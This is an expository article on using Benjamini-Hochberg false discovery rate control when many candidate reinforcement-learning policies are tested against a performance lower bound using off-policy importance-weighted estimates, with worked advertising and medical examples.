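# Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery rate control for testing many candidate policies in safe reinforcement learning

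## Testing one policy against a lower bound, and what changes with many

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a statistical rule for running many tests at once while limiting the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it with examples from medical trials. In safe reinforcement learning, the findings are policies that pass a test. A learning system proposes new policies, or ways of acting, someone checks each one against logged data, and those that pass may go into use. Each check has a small chance of letting a bad policy through, and these chances add up when many policies are tested.

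Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. At each step, a system observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A trajectory is one complete run of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Returns vary between runs of the same policy, so the quantity of interest is the expected return ρ(π), the average over all the trajectories that π would produce.

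Online advertising is the running example here. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe systems at Adobe in which a trajectory is the history of one user's visits to a website. The state is a list of the user's features, the action is the offer the site shows, and the reward is 1 if the user accepts the offer and 0 if not. Without a discount, ρ(π) is the average number of acceptances per user. They count acceptances per user rather than per visit because a policy can change how often people come back, and an offer that loses a click today may lead to several later.

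The behaviour policy is the one that was running when the site collected its logs. A candidate policy is one that a learning algorithm has proposed but nobody has yet accepted for deployment. Running the candidate on the live site would show how good it is, but a bad candidate would serve visitors poorly. So the user of the system (here, the company) sets a performance lower bound ρ−, the expected return that a policy must reach to count as safe, and uses the old logs to test whether the candidate reaches it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets ρ− in its experiments to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so "safe" means "no worse than the current policy". A more demanding user can set ρ− higher.

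A policy is unsafe if its true expected return is below ρ−, regardless of any test result. Usage differs between papers. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) calls such a policy "bad" and reserves "safe" for a policy that the data support.

Safety here refers to the average return, not the worst episode. Suppose there are two treatment policies for a serious disease, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1. The even policy gives every patient 0.60. The uneven policy gives 95% of patients 0.70 and the other 5% zero, for an expected return of 0.665. If ρ− is 0.62, the uneven policy is safe and the even one is unsafe. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to change the reward to penalize the bad outcomes, or use other methods. Thomas points to control theory, which can guarantee that a system never enters certain states but usually requires detailed knowledge of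 how the system behaves. He also notes that the logged data must still reflect the conditions in which the new policy will run. Data from before a bacterium became resistant to a drug will overstate the return of any policy that prescribes the drug.

### Estimating a policy from another policy's logs

The logs show what happened under the behaviour policy. To learn about the candidate from them, one reweights each trajectory by how much likelier the candidate was to produce it. With b for the behaviour policy and R for the logged return of a trajectory of T steps, the importance-weighted return is

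R × π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T).

Suppose the site showed offers A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the candidate would show A with probability 0.8 to users of a certain kind. One such user visited twice, saw A both times and clicked once. The return is 1 and the weight is (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56, so the importance-weighted return is 2.56. Another user of the same kind saw B twice and also clicked once. The candidate would rarely show B twice to such a user, so the weight is (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16 and the importance-weighted return is only 0.16.

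The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of ρ(π). The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities of producing each state and reward. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the weight equals Pr(trajectory under π) / Pr(trajectory under b). The expected value over logs from b is the sum, over all trajectories, of each weighted return times Pr(trajectory under b). That probability cancels the weight's denominator, leaving the sum of R × Pr(trajectory under π), which is the definition of ρ(π).

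The logs must include the behaviour policy's action probabilities, or enough information to reconstruct them. The behaviour policy must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If it never takes one of them, the logs contain no data on that action's consequences, and part of the sum is missing. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that when returns are nonnegative, this error can only make the estimate too low on average, which is the cautious direction.

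Reweighting increases variance. In the example with two offers, a user who saw A on 20 visits in a row would have a weight of 1.6²⁰, about 12,000, so a single click from that user would count for more than thousands of ordinary clicks. Thomas and colleagues computed 100,000 importance-weighted returns on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The mean was 0.191 and the largest return was about 316, but the largest possible value was around 10^9.4. An average of such returns can be far from the true mean, and a decision about deployment has to allow for that error.

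### The test for one candidate

The allowance takes the form of a lower confidence bound L, computed from the importance-weighted returns so that L exceeds the true ρ(π) with probability at most δ. A concentration inequality, a t-test or a bootstrap can each supply such a bound, under different assumptions. The user chooses the tolerated error rate δ, typically 0.05. The candidate passes if L is at least ρ−. Both ρ− and L are lower bounds, but the user chooses ρ− in advance and computes L from the data.

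An unsafe candidate has ρ(π) below ρ−. It passes only if L reaches ρ−, so L must exceed ρ(π), which happens with probability at most δ. In hypothesis testing terms, the null hypothesis is that the policy is unsafe, and the test rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. A policy is accepted if it passes, and a false acceptance is the acceptance of an unsafe policy.

Thomas and colleagues ran this comparison for an advertising policy, on a simulator built from the real data of a Fortune 50 company's website. Each simulated user made 20 visits, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement using 31 features. The behaviour policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the candidate about 0.086, roughly 12% more. They knew both figures only because they could run each policy a million times in the simulator, which a company with only logs cannot do. From 2 million logged trajectories,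 the 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate was 0.077, so with ρ− at 0.0765 the candidate narrowly passes. With 5 million trajectories the bound rose to 0.0803. The test therefore needed data from millions of users to accept the better policy, and even with 5 million the guaranteed gain was less than half the real one.

A candidate that fails the test may still be safe, because it fails whether there is evidence of harm or just too little evidence of safety. A test that never accepted any candidate would also satisfy the error guarantee.

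The guarantee limits how often the test accepts an unsafe policy, but not the share of accepted policies that are unsafe. Thomas illustrates this with an extreme example in which the user sets ρ− above what even the best possible policy can earn. Every policy is then unsafe. The test still accepts one at most 5% of the time, but any policy it accepts is certain to be unsafe. It would therefore be wrong to say that an accepted policy is "safe with 95% confidence".

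### From two candidates to a hundred

Thomas and colleagues consider a user who tests two candidates on the same logs and deploys either one that passes. If both candidates are unsafe, each has a chance of up to δ of passing by luck, and the user makes a mistake if either passes. The chance of a mistake can therefore be as large as 2δ, or 10% when the user asked for at most 5%.

The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most 2δ, and it reaches 2δ only if the two false acceptances never happen together. If the two tests are independent and δ = 0.05, the chance that neither candidate passes is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is 9.75%. For r independent candidates, all unsafe and all just below ρ−, this chance is 1 − 0.95^r, which is 40% for 10 candidates, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100.

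That calculation assumes true returns just below ρ−, where an unsafe policy's chance of passing approaches its maximum, δ. The chance is smaller for policies further below the bound. Suppose a candidate's true return is one standard error below ρ−, where the standard error measures how far the average of the importance-weighted returns typically differs from the true return. If that average is roughly normal, a passing estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above ρ−, or 2.645 above the candidate's true return, which happens with probability about 0.004. The table gives the chance of at least one false acceptance among independent candidates at several distances below ρ−.

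| True return below ρ− by | Chance that one passes | At least one of 10 | At least one of 20 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost nothing | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| half a standard error | 1.6% | 15% | 28% | 80% |
| one standard error | 0.4% | 4% | 8% | 34% |
| two standard errors | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

More data moves candidates down this table because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Four times the data turns a shortfall of half a standard error into one of a full standard error, which lowers the risk for 100 candidates from 80% to 34%. Very bad policies pose little risk at any number of candidates a user is likely to test. The risk comes mainly from policies slightly below ρ−, and a learning system can produce many of these, especially if ρ− is the return of the current policy and the candidates are small variations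 on it.

Some tests also have error rates below their nominal level. Thomas and colleagues tried their most conservative type of bound 100,000 times on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, at a nominal 5% error rate, and it never exceeded the true mean. Repeating such a test across many policies raises the chance of a false acceptance very little, but the test also has a low chance of accepting safe policies.

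The chance of at least one false acceptance also depends on how the tests are related. If a hundred candidates are copies of one unsafe policy, tested on the same trajectories, they all pass or all fail together, so the chance is 5%, the same as for a single candidate. Real candidates fall somewhere between identical and independent, since they are tested on the same logs and often behave similarly.

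Dependence between tests does not change the expected number of false acceptances. If a hundred unsafe candidates each pass with probability 0.05, five pass on average, because averages add whether or not the events are related. Independent tests produce a few false acceptances in nearly every batch, whereas identical candidates produce none in 95 batches out of 100 and a hundred in each of the other five. The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore very different in the two cases, so it matters whether a user limits that chance or the average count.

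### Counting the errors: FWER, FDP and FDR

Let r be the number of candidates that the user tests together and r0 the number of them that are unsafe. Let A be the number of accepted policies and F the number of false acceptances. Every candidate falls into one of four cells:

| | Fails | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | r0 − F | F | r0 |
| Safe candidates | (r − r0) − (A − F) | A − F | r − r0 |
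| Total | r − A | A | r |

The user sees only the bottom row. Even after the test, they cannot compute r0 and F, because that requires knowing the true expected returns.

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false acceptance, P(F ≥ 1). This probability rose to 40%, 64% and 99% above. One false acceptance counts the same as fifty, and one among two accepted policies counts the same as one among two hundred.

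Benjamini and Hochberg reasoned that in many problems an error does less damage when there are more correct findings around it, so they proposed counting errors relative to the number of findings instead. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is F divided by A in one batch of tests, or zero if nothing passes. If twelve policies pass and three of them are unsafe, the FDP is 0.25. Like F, the FDP is random, and the user never observes it. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over all the data sets that could have arisen.

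If every candidate is unsafe, the FDR equals the FWER. Any acceptance is then false, so F equals A, and the FDP is 1 if any candidate passes and 0 if none does. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP, so here it equals the probability that at least one candidate passes, P(F ≥ 1), which is the FWER.

Now suppose that some candidates are safe. When F is zero, the FDP is zero. When F is at least 1, the FDP is at most 1, and it is below 1 if any safe policy also passes. The FDP is therefore never larger than an indicator that equals 1 if there is a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. Taking expected values of both shows that the FDR is never larger than the FWER, so a procedure that keeps the FWER at or below 5% also keeps the FDR at or below 5%. A procedure that only keeps the FDR at or below 5% can have an FWER above 5%, which allows it to accept more policies.

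The definition of the FDR depends on counting an empty batch as zero. A user might prefer to control the average of F/A over only those batches in which something passes, but Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure that ever accepts anything can do this in all cases. If every candidate is unsafe, as in Thomas's example of the unreachable ρ−, F/A is 1 in every batch with an acceptance, and so is its average. The FDR avoids this problem because it equals that conditional average multiplied by P(A ≥ 1), the chance that anything passes, which a procedure can make small. The ratio of averages, E(F)/E(A), can't be controlled in all cases either, because it is also 1 when every candidate is unsafe.

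A mixed batch shows how much these rates can differ. Suppose a learning system proposes 100 candidates, of which 90 are unsafe, with performance just below ρ−, and 10 are safe, each with an 80% chance of passing. The user tests them all at δ = 0.05 without correcting for multiple tests. On average, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 unsafe policies and 10 × 0.8 = 8 safe ones pass. Each unsafe candidate had only a 5% chance of passing, yet about 36% of the 12.5 accepted policies are unsafe. The FDR itself is slightly lower, about 35% if the tests are independent, because it is an average of ratios rather than a ratio of averages.

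The share of accepted policies that are unsafe depends heavily on the mix of candidates. With 50 candidates just below the bound and 50 safe ones, an average of 2.5 unsafe and 40 safe policies pass, so about 6% of the accepted policies are unsafe. With 99 unsafe candidates and one safe one, an average of 4.95 unsafe and 0.8 safe policies pass, and the unsafe share is 86%. The FWER differs much less between these cases. For independent tests, it is 92% in the batch with 50 unsafe candidates and 99% in the other two, even though many users would be happy with the policies accepted from the half-and-half batch.

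The unsafe candidates' distance from the bound matters as much as the mix of safe and unsafe candidates. If the 90 unsafe candidates in the first batch were one standard error lower, only about 0.37 of them would pass on average instead of 4.5, and the unsafe share of passing candidates would fall from 36% to about 4%. The user cannot see the mix or the distances beforehand, and so has no direct way to tell whether an uncorrected 5% test will be harmless or badly misleading for a given batch.

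### One candidate, tested once

Thomas and colleagues cite Benjamini and Hochberg on the problem of multiple testing, but they avoid it by running only one test rather than correcting for many. Their algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories into a training set and four fifths into a test set. It can compare any number of policies on the training set before choosing a single candidate. It then computes that candidate's lower confidence bound once, on the test set. If the bound reaches ρ−, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

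The candidate is fixed before the test set is used, so an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, no matter how the search chose it or how many policies it considered. A poor search wastes the test on a poor candidate, but the test is still valid.

Without the split, error rates are higher than the figures for 10, 20 or 100 candidates suggest, because those figures assume the candidates were chosen before seeing the data. A search that picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound and then tests it on the same data has in effect tested every policy it considered and kept the one whose bound was highest, partly by chance. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and found error rates well above the allowed level. He compares it to a scientist who forms a hypothesis from a data set and then uses the same data to confirm it.

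The algorithm can test only one candidate, and the policy with the highest estimated return may be a poor choice. Its importance-weighted returns can vary so much that its lower confidence bound falls below ρ−. The algorithm therefore uses the training set to predict the bound each policy would get on the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. With little data, this search tends to overfit, choosing a policy that does very well on the training trajectories and then fails the test. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate may move from the initial policy. For instance, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, a mixture with half its weight on that policy takes the action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7.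 They use cross-validation on the training set to choose how much movement to permit.

On mountain car, the most cautious of the three bounds tested produced improvements from 900 trajectories, or from 400 with the cross-validated limit. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

The split still has drawbacks. Using a fifth of the data for training increases the standard error by about 12%, a small increase, and any method that learns candidates from logs has to accept a similar one. The larger problem arises when the single candidate fails. The user cannot just test the runner-up on the same four fifths, because two tests on one test set bring back the two-policy problem. A second attempt with the full guarantee requires new trajectories, or a decision in advance to divide the significance level between the attempts.

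Thomas defends the arrangement because nothing in his setting requires several hypotheses. He argues that a drug trial has to examine many symptoms, whereas a policy search can nominate just one policy, and that correcting for multiple tests would only make each test less efficient with data. This seems right for a user who wants one better policy, but it does not help a user who wants several. A company may want several sound policies so that it can choose among them later, using criteria that the reward leaves out. It may also want to run different policies side by side, as in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), which uses the variety among deployed policies to gather more informative data.

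Suppose a safe candidate has an 80% chance of passing a 5% test on the full test set, which puts its true return about 2.5 standard errors above ρ−. If the user splits the test set into ten equal parts and tests each of ten candidates on its own part, every standard error grows by a factor of √10 and the candidate's chance of passing falls to about 20%. Splitting makes the ten tests independent but does not remove the inflation, because if all ten candidates are just below the bound, the chance of at least one false acceptance is still 40%.

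The oldest correction, Bonferroni, tests each of the r candidates at level δ/r on the whole test set. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the FWER stays at or below δ however the tests depend on each other. The same safe policy now passes 46% of the time with ten candidates and 21% of the time with a hundred. This is better than splitting the data, but it still rejects more than half of the good policies to guard against even one false acceptance. A user who will deploy only one policy may need that standard, but others may not.

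Later work on learning policies from logs has tried to avoid both drawbacks. *CSPI-MT* (Kallus, 2024) considers policies that switch from one action to another at a cutoff. It tests several candidate cutoffs against the baseline while keeping the rate of adopting a worse policy within a preset limit. The reported gains were largest when safety requirements were strict and the data were noisy. *SNPL* (2025) is designed for large classes of policies and weak signals, where data-splitting and multiple-testing corrections become inefficient. To avoid both, it performs inference while it learns.

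## Getting a valid p-value for each candidate

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure takes a p-value for each candidate as input. A safety test usually gives only a lower confidence bound L and a pass or fail at a single error rate. This is too coarse for BH, which has to distinguish a candidate that only just passes at 5% from one that would also pass at 0.1%. A p-value is a number computed from the data that makes this distinction. If a policy is unsafe, its p-value falls at or below any given threshold t with probability at most t.

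### From a lower bound to a p-value

Let L(δ) be the lower bound computed with error rate δ. This bound rises with δ because more error is tolerated. The p-value is the smallest δ at which L(δ) reaches ρ−. A candidate with a p-value of 0.008 passes if the error rate is at least 0.8% and fails otherwise.

If an unsafe policy has a p-value at or below t, then L(t) is at least ρ−, which is above the policy's true return. A valid bound exceeds the true return with probability at most t, so an unsafe policy gets a p-value at or below t with probability at most t, as validity requires. The argument works for any type of bound whose guarantee holds at every error rate, not only at 0.05.

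Student's t-test gives the simplest formula. Let X̄ be the mean of the n importance-weighted returns and s their standard deviation. Let q(δ) be the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. The bound is

L(δ) = X̄ − q(δ) × s/√n.

Setting L(δ) equal to ρ− and solving for δ gives

The test statistic is T = (X̄ − ρ−) / (s/√n), and the p-value is the probability that a t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds T.

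T is the number of standard errors by which the estimate exceeds ρ−. Suppose an advertiser sets ρ− at 0.080 acceptances per user and has 10,000 logged trajectories. A candidate's importance-weighted returns have mean 0.092 and standard deviation 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/100 = 0.005, so T = 0.012/0.005 = 2.4 and p = 0.0082. The lower bounds agree with this:

| Error rate δ | Lower bound L(δ) | Reaches 0.080? |
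|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0838 | yes |
| 1% | 0.0804 | yes |
| 0.82% | 0.0800 | just |
| 0.5% | 0.0791 | no |

The p-value is not the probability that the policy is unsafe, which also depends on the mix of candidates.

### Three bounds and their assumptions

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the bound L: a concentration inequality with truncated returns, Student's t-test and a bootstrap. All three require independent trajectories, but they differ in what they assume about the distribution of the importance-weighted returns. Weaker assumptions give a wider gap between the estimate and the bound.

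A concentration inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Standard ones depend on the largest possible weighted return, which importance weights make enormous. On the mountain car data, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds from 100,000 trajectories whose weighted returns averaged 0.191. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which uses only the mean and the range, gave about −5.8 million. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave about −130,000. Both bounds are useless because true returns in that problem lie between 0 and 1.

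Their solution is to replace every return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. The range is now c instead of the largest possible value. With Ȳ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the truncated returns, the bound is

L(δ) = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

On the same mountain car data, it came to 0.154, with the best threshold around 100. Anderson's inequality, an older method that depends on the largest observed return rather than the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

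The proof holds only if the threshold c does not depend on the returns under test. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose c using a twentieth of the test data and compute the bound from the rest. To get a p-value, the user should also keep c the same at every error rate δ, because if c changed with δ, L(δ) could fall as δ increases when it should rise.

This bound also has an exact p-value. Let u = √ln(2/δ). Setting L(δ) equal to ρ− gives a quadratic equation in u:

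7c/(3(n − 1)) × u² + s√(2/n) × u = Ȳ − ρ−.

If Ȳ is above ρ−, the equation has one positive solution, u, and p is the smaller of 2 × exp(−u²) and 1. Otherwise, p is 1.

In the advertiser's example, suppose that truncating at c = 10 leaves the mean and standard deviation almost unchanged. Then u is about 1.21 and p is about 0.46, compared with 0.0082 from the t-test on the same data. With the same mean and spread, the t-test would need about 4,700 trajectories to reach p = 0.05, and the truncated bound would need about 25,000.

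Student's t-test computes a p-value by assuming that the average of the returns is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this becomes true as the number of returns n grows, but n may need to be very large if a few importance weights are huge. The p-value is therefore only approximate, and the test's error rate can exceed δ.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the mean return from the data. It draws n returns at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, records their mean and repeats this 2,000 times. In the simplest version, L(0.05) is the value that 5% of these means fall below, and the p-value is the fraction of the means below ρ−. The bias-corrected and accelerated version (BCa), which Thomas and colleagues use, adjusts the percentile for bias and skewness. Both versions assume that resampling from the data imitates drawing new data, an assumption that fails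 when the sample contains none of the rare, very large returns.

Testing a hundred candidates takes many more than 2,000 resamples. With only 2,000, a plain 5% bound rests on about the 100th smallest resampled mean, a 0.5% bound on the 10th, and a 0.05% bound on the smallest. If none of the 2,000 resampled means falls below ρ−, the user should report p = 1/2,001 rather than 0, following the usual convention of adding one to both the count and the total.

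### The gamma simulation

To compare error rates, Thomas and colleagues drew artificial returns from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They used between 20 and 2,000 samples, computed a 95% lower bound by each method, and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality's bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and rose towards 5% as the sample grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

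Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials and as few as five samples. BCa's error rate was above 5%, though close to it over most of the range. So BCa gives the tightest bounds partly because its error rate reaches the full 5% allowed, and sometimes slightly exceeds it.

The t-test errs on the cautious side here. An average of such data is too high mainly when the sample contains some unusually large values, and those values also increase the standard deviation, which reduces the lower bound.

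This is a mild test for methods meant for importance-weighted returns. The largest of 2,000 draws from this gamma distribution is typically about five times the mean, but the largest weighted return in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The simulation also checks only the 5% level, but BH depends on much smaller p-values.

The failure was worse in Thomas's gridworld experiments, where he combined BCa with weighted importance sampling. This estimator divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return observed under the behaviour policy. The estimate moves towards the candidate's return only as data accumulate. When the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy and trajectories were few, the bound exceeded the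 candidate's true return far more than 5% of the time.

Thomas considers this tolerable when the aim is to beat the behaviour policy, because the bound will still rarely exceed the behaviour policy's return. This reasoning doesn't apply if a user sets ρ− below that return, for instance to accept a slightly worse but cheaper policy. A candidate whose return is below ρ− could then pass because its estimate mostly reflects the behaviour policy's return.

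### Why BH needs accurate small p-values

A single test at the 5% level needs an accurate p-value only near 0.05. BH compares the k-th smallest of r p-values with kδ/r, so with δ = 0.05 the smallest threshold is 0.005 for ten candidates and 0.0005 for a hundred. Under a normal approximation, these thresholds correspond to estimates 2.58 and 3.29 standard errors above ρ−, compared with 1.645 for the single test. The approximation has to be accurate that far into the tail, where few data support it.

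Fan, Hall and Yao (2006), in *To How Many Simultaneous Hypothesis Tests*, studied this problem for genetic data, where researchers run thousands of tests on small samples. They note that the error in a p-value must be small relative to the threshold. An error of 0.002 hardly matters at a threshold of 0.05, but it is four times a threshold of 0.0005. In their example, a t-statistic of 6.7 from six observations gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.001 with a t table and about 0.00000000002 with a normal table, though people use both tables as approximations.

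Fan and colleagues then ask how fast the number of tests N can grow with the sample size n before the overall error rate becomes inaccurate. With normal or t approximations, log N must grow more slowly than the cube root of n. With a bootstrap, log N can grow almost as fast as the square root of n, but their proof assumes bounded data. Importance-weighted returns usually have an upper bound, but one as large as 10^9.4, as in mountain car, provides little assurance at realistic sample sizes.

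These are statements about growth, so they don't give a safe number of candidates for a particular log. They do identify skewness, the lopsidedness of the distribution, as the main source of trouble. If κ is the skewness of the returns and T the number of standard errors required, the true error rate of a one-sided t-test for a high mean is roughly the nominal rate multiplied by

exp(−T³κ / (3√n)).

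Because T is cubed, an error that is negligible at 5% can be large at 0.05%. Positive skewness, meaning a long tail of high values, makes the test too cautious. For the gamma data, the formula gives an error rate of about 3% with 20 samples and 4.8% with 2,000. This fits the gradual rise in the t-test's error rate in the simulation.

Negative skewness, which occurs when returns are usually high and failures are rare, makes the t-test too lenient. Suppose a candidate treatment policy succeeds for 98% of patients, with return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ρ− is just above 0.98. Suppose also that the candidate is so close to the behaviour policy that all the weights are nearly 1. About 20 failures are expected among 1,000 patients, but the t-test accepts the policy if there happen to be sufficiently few.

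| Nominal error rate | Accepts if failures number at most | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 11 | 2.0% |
| 0.05% | 9 | 0.5% |

The true error rate is about 1.3 times the nominal rate at 5%, four times at 0.5%, and nine times at 0.05%. Suppose a user runs BH with a 5% false discovery rate target on ten such candidates, all unsafe and tested on separate data. The chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.005, which is enough for BH to accept a candidate, is nearly 20%. Every acceptance would be false, so the actual false discovery rate is at least that high.

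Liu and Shao (2013), in *Phase Transition and Regularized Bootstrap in Large Scale t-tests*, ran BH with a target false discovery rate of 10% on 500 tests, 5% of which had a real effect. Each test had 30 observations from an exponential distribution. With p-values from the t distribution, the false discovery rate was 31%, and it was still 25% with 50 observations per test. Their bootstrap p-values gave rates of 6% and 9%, respectively. They also prove that with skewed data, the false discovery rate can approach 100% if the number of tests grows fast enough relative to the sample size.

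Their tests were two-sided, and because exponential data are positively skewed, the excess errors came from averages that were too low. A safety test accepts a policy only when its average is high, so it would not have made those errors. An advertiser whose users rarely click also has positively skewed data, and would mostly lose power. A hospital whose patients rarely fail to recover has negatively skewed data, which can lead it to accept policies falsely.

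The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and Shao found it very conservative on symmetric, heavy-tailed data, where the normal approximation controlled the false discovery rate best. They propose discarding extreme observations before resampling, with a cutoff chosen by cross-validation. This kept the false discovery rate near its target on their skewed data and detected more real effects than the ordinary bootstrap on their heavy-tailed data. They tested it on ordinary samples, not importance-weighted returns.

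The truncated concentration inequality avoids the problem because its guarantee holds at every δ and every sample size. It needs more trajectories than the t-test, but the ratio falls at smaller thresholds. When there are enough data for the term with c to be negligible, the ratio is about 2.7 at an error rate of 5% and about 1.5 at 0.05%. For a hundred candidates with large weights, the inequality is the safest choice of the three. For ten candidates close to the behaviour policy, with thousands of trajectories and no strong negative skewness, t-test p-values are reasonable. E-values, statistics whose expected value is at most 1 for an unsafe policy, also avoid tail approximations.

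### Choosing ρ−

If the user fixes ρ− before looking at the test data, "this policy's expected return is below ρ−" is an ordinary null hypothesis and the p-values above apply. The threshold can come from a business target, a regulation or an old estimate, and the test shows whether the candidate reaches it.

The p-value is valid when the user chooses ρ− before seeing the results. For their advertising policy, Thomas and colleagues plot the confidence that the return reaches each possible lower bound, which amounts to one minus the p-value for each choice of ρ−. The plot is useful for judging how much improvement the data support. But if a user reads off the highest ρ− that the candidate can pass and then reports a test against it, the candidate is certain to pass.

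When ρ− is meant to be the current policy's return, users have to estimate it, as Thomas and colleagues did in their policy improvement experiments. Cho, Kallus and colleagues object in *CSPI-MT* that the test then ignores the uncertainty in this estimate. Suppose the advertiser estimates the behaviour policy's return from a separate log of the same size. The returns in that log have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the candidate's weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is then about 17% larger than the test assumes. If the two policies are equally good, a test at 5% wrongly declares an improvement about 8% of the time, and a test at 0.5% does so about 1.4% of the time.

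If ρ− is estimated from the test trajectories, the null hypothesis changes with the data. The candidate's estimate may then be correlated with the estimate of ρ−, which can make the test too strict or too lenient depending on the strength of the correlation. All candidates also share any error in the estimate of ρ−, so an estimate that is too low by chance makes every candidate look better.

The solution is to test the difference directly. For each trajectory with return R and importance weight w, compute

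D = R × w − R = R × (w − 1).

The first term has expected value ρ(π) and the second has the behaviour policy's expected return, so the average of D is an unbiased estimate of the improvement. The null hypothesis is now that the expected value of D is below zero, so the threshold doesn't have to be estimated. For the t-test, T is the mean of D divided by its standard error. In the earlier example of two users who each clicked once, the weights were 2.56 and 0.16, so D is 1.56 for the first user and −0.84 for the second. D is zero for a user who never clicked.

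Differences can also vary much less than weighted returns. Suppose 8% of users click once, the rest never do, and the weights are 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, almost unrelated to the clicks. The standard deviation is about 0.28 for the weighted returns and about 0.057 for the differences, so detecting the same gain takes roughly 1/24 as many trajectories with differences. This advantage shrinks as the candidate moves away from the behaviour policy and the weights spread out.

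The truncated inequality requires nonnegative values, but D can be negative. If returns lie between 0 and 1, D is at least −1, so the user can add 1 to every difference and test whether the mean exceeds 1. A user who requires a minimum improvement can test against a higher threshold, fixed in advance.

Cho and colleagues also test differences, but they add a model that predicts each outcome from the user's features and apply importance weights only to the part the model fails to predict. With large samples and sufficiently accurate models, this gives the smallest standard error in a broad class of estimators. At δ = 0.05, their method accepted a better policy more than twice as often as the weighted t-test in two simulated problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. A version based on the Hoeffding inequality accepted no candidates, even though at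 least half of them were better than the baseline.

### When the p-values are wrong

A candidate trained on the test data gets a p-value that is too small. In a simulation by Cho and colleagues where no policy could beat the baseline, adopting the policy with the highest estimated gain, without a separate test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. Reusing a test set after its results have guided a later search causes the same problem. The problem shows up only on fresh trajectories, where the estimated return drops and the p-value rises. The user can prevent it by recording which trajectories each search has used and by keeping all of one person's visits together in either the training set or the test set.

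Large weights can leave too few effective samples. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 trajectories have weight 0.5 and ten have weight 500. The average weight is almost exactly 1, as it should be, but the effective sample size is about 40. A quick check is to remove the trajectory with the largest weighted return and recompute the p-value. If it changes a lot, the approximate methods are unreliable and the user needs more data or a candidate closer to the behaviour policy.

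If the behaviour policy never took some of the candidate's actions, the average weight tends to fall below 1, because the expected weight equals the share of the candidate's trajectories that the behaviour policy could have produced. A low average can also mean that rare large weights haven't appeared yet, so the user should check the logged action probabilities directly. With nonnegative returns, the missing actions only make the test more conservative, but if returns are negative because rewards are costs, the estimate leaves out the costs of the missing trajectories and a harmful policy can look good. Rescaling the returns to between 0 and 1 before weighting prevents this.

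If the environment changes, the p-value is still correct for the old conditions but may be wrong for the new ones. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. One sign of change is a month-to-month drift in the behaviour policy's return. Testing the difference between the candidate's return and the behaviour policy's return helps if the change affects both equally, but not if it mainly affects the actions the candidate prefers. The behaviour policy's average may then hardly move, so the user should also compare the returns that follow each action in early and late logs, and keep monitoring the candidate's return after deployment.

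## Running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the candidates

Once every candidate has a valid p-value, BH needs only sorting and comparison. The user fixes the level δ and the list of r candidates before looking at the test data, and then takes these steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the r candidates.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the k-th smallest p(k).
3. Give each rank k the threshold kδ/r.
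4. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most kδ/r.
5. Accept the k candidates with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, accept none.

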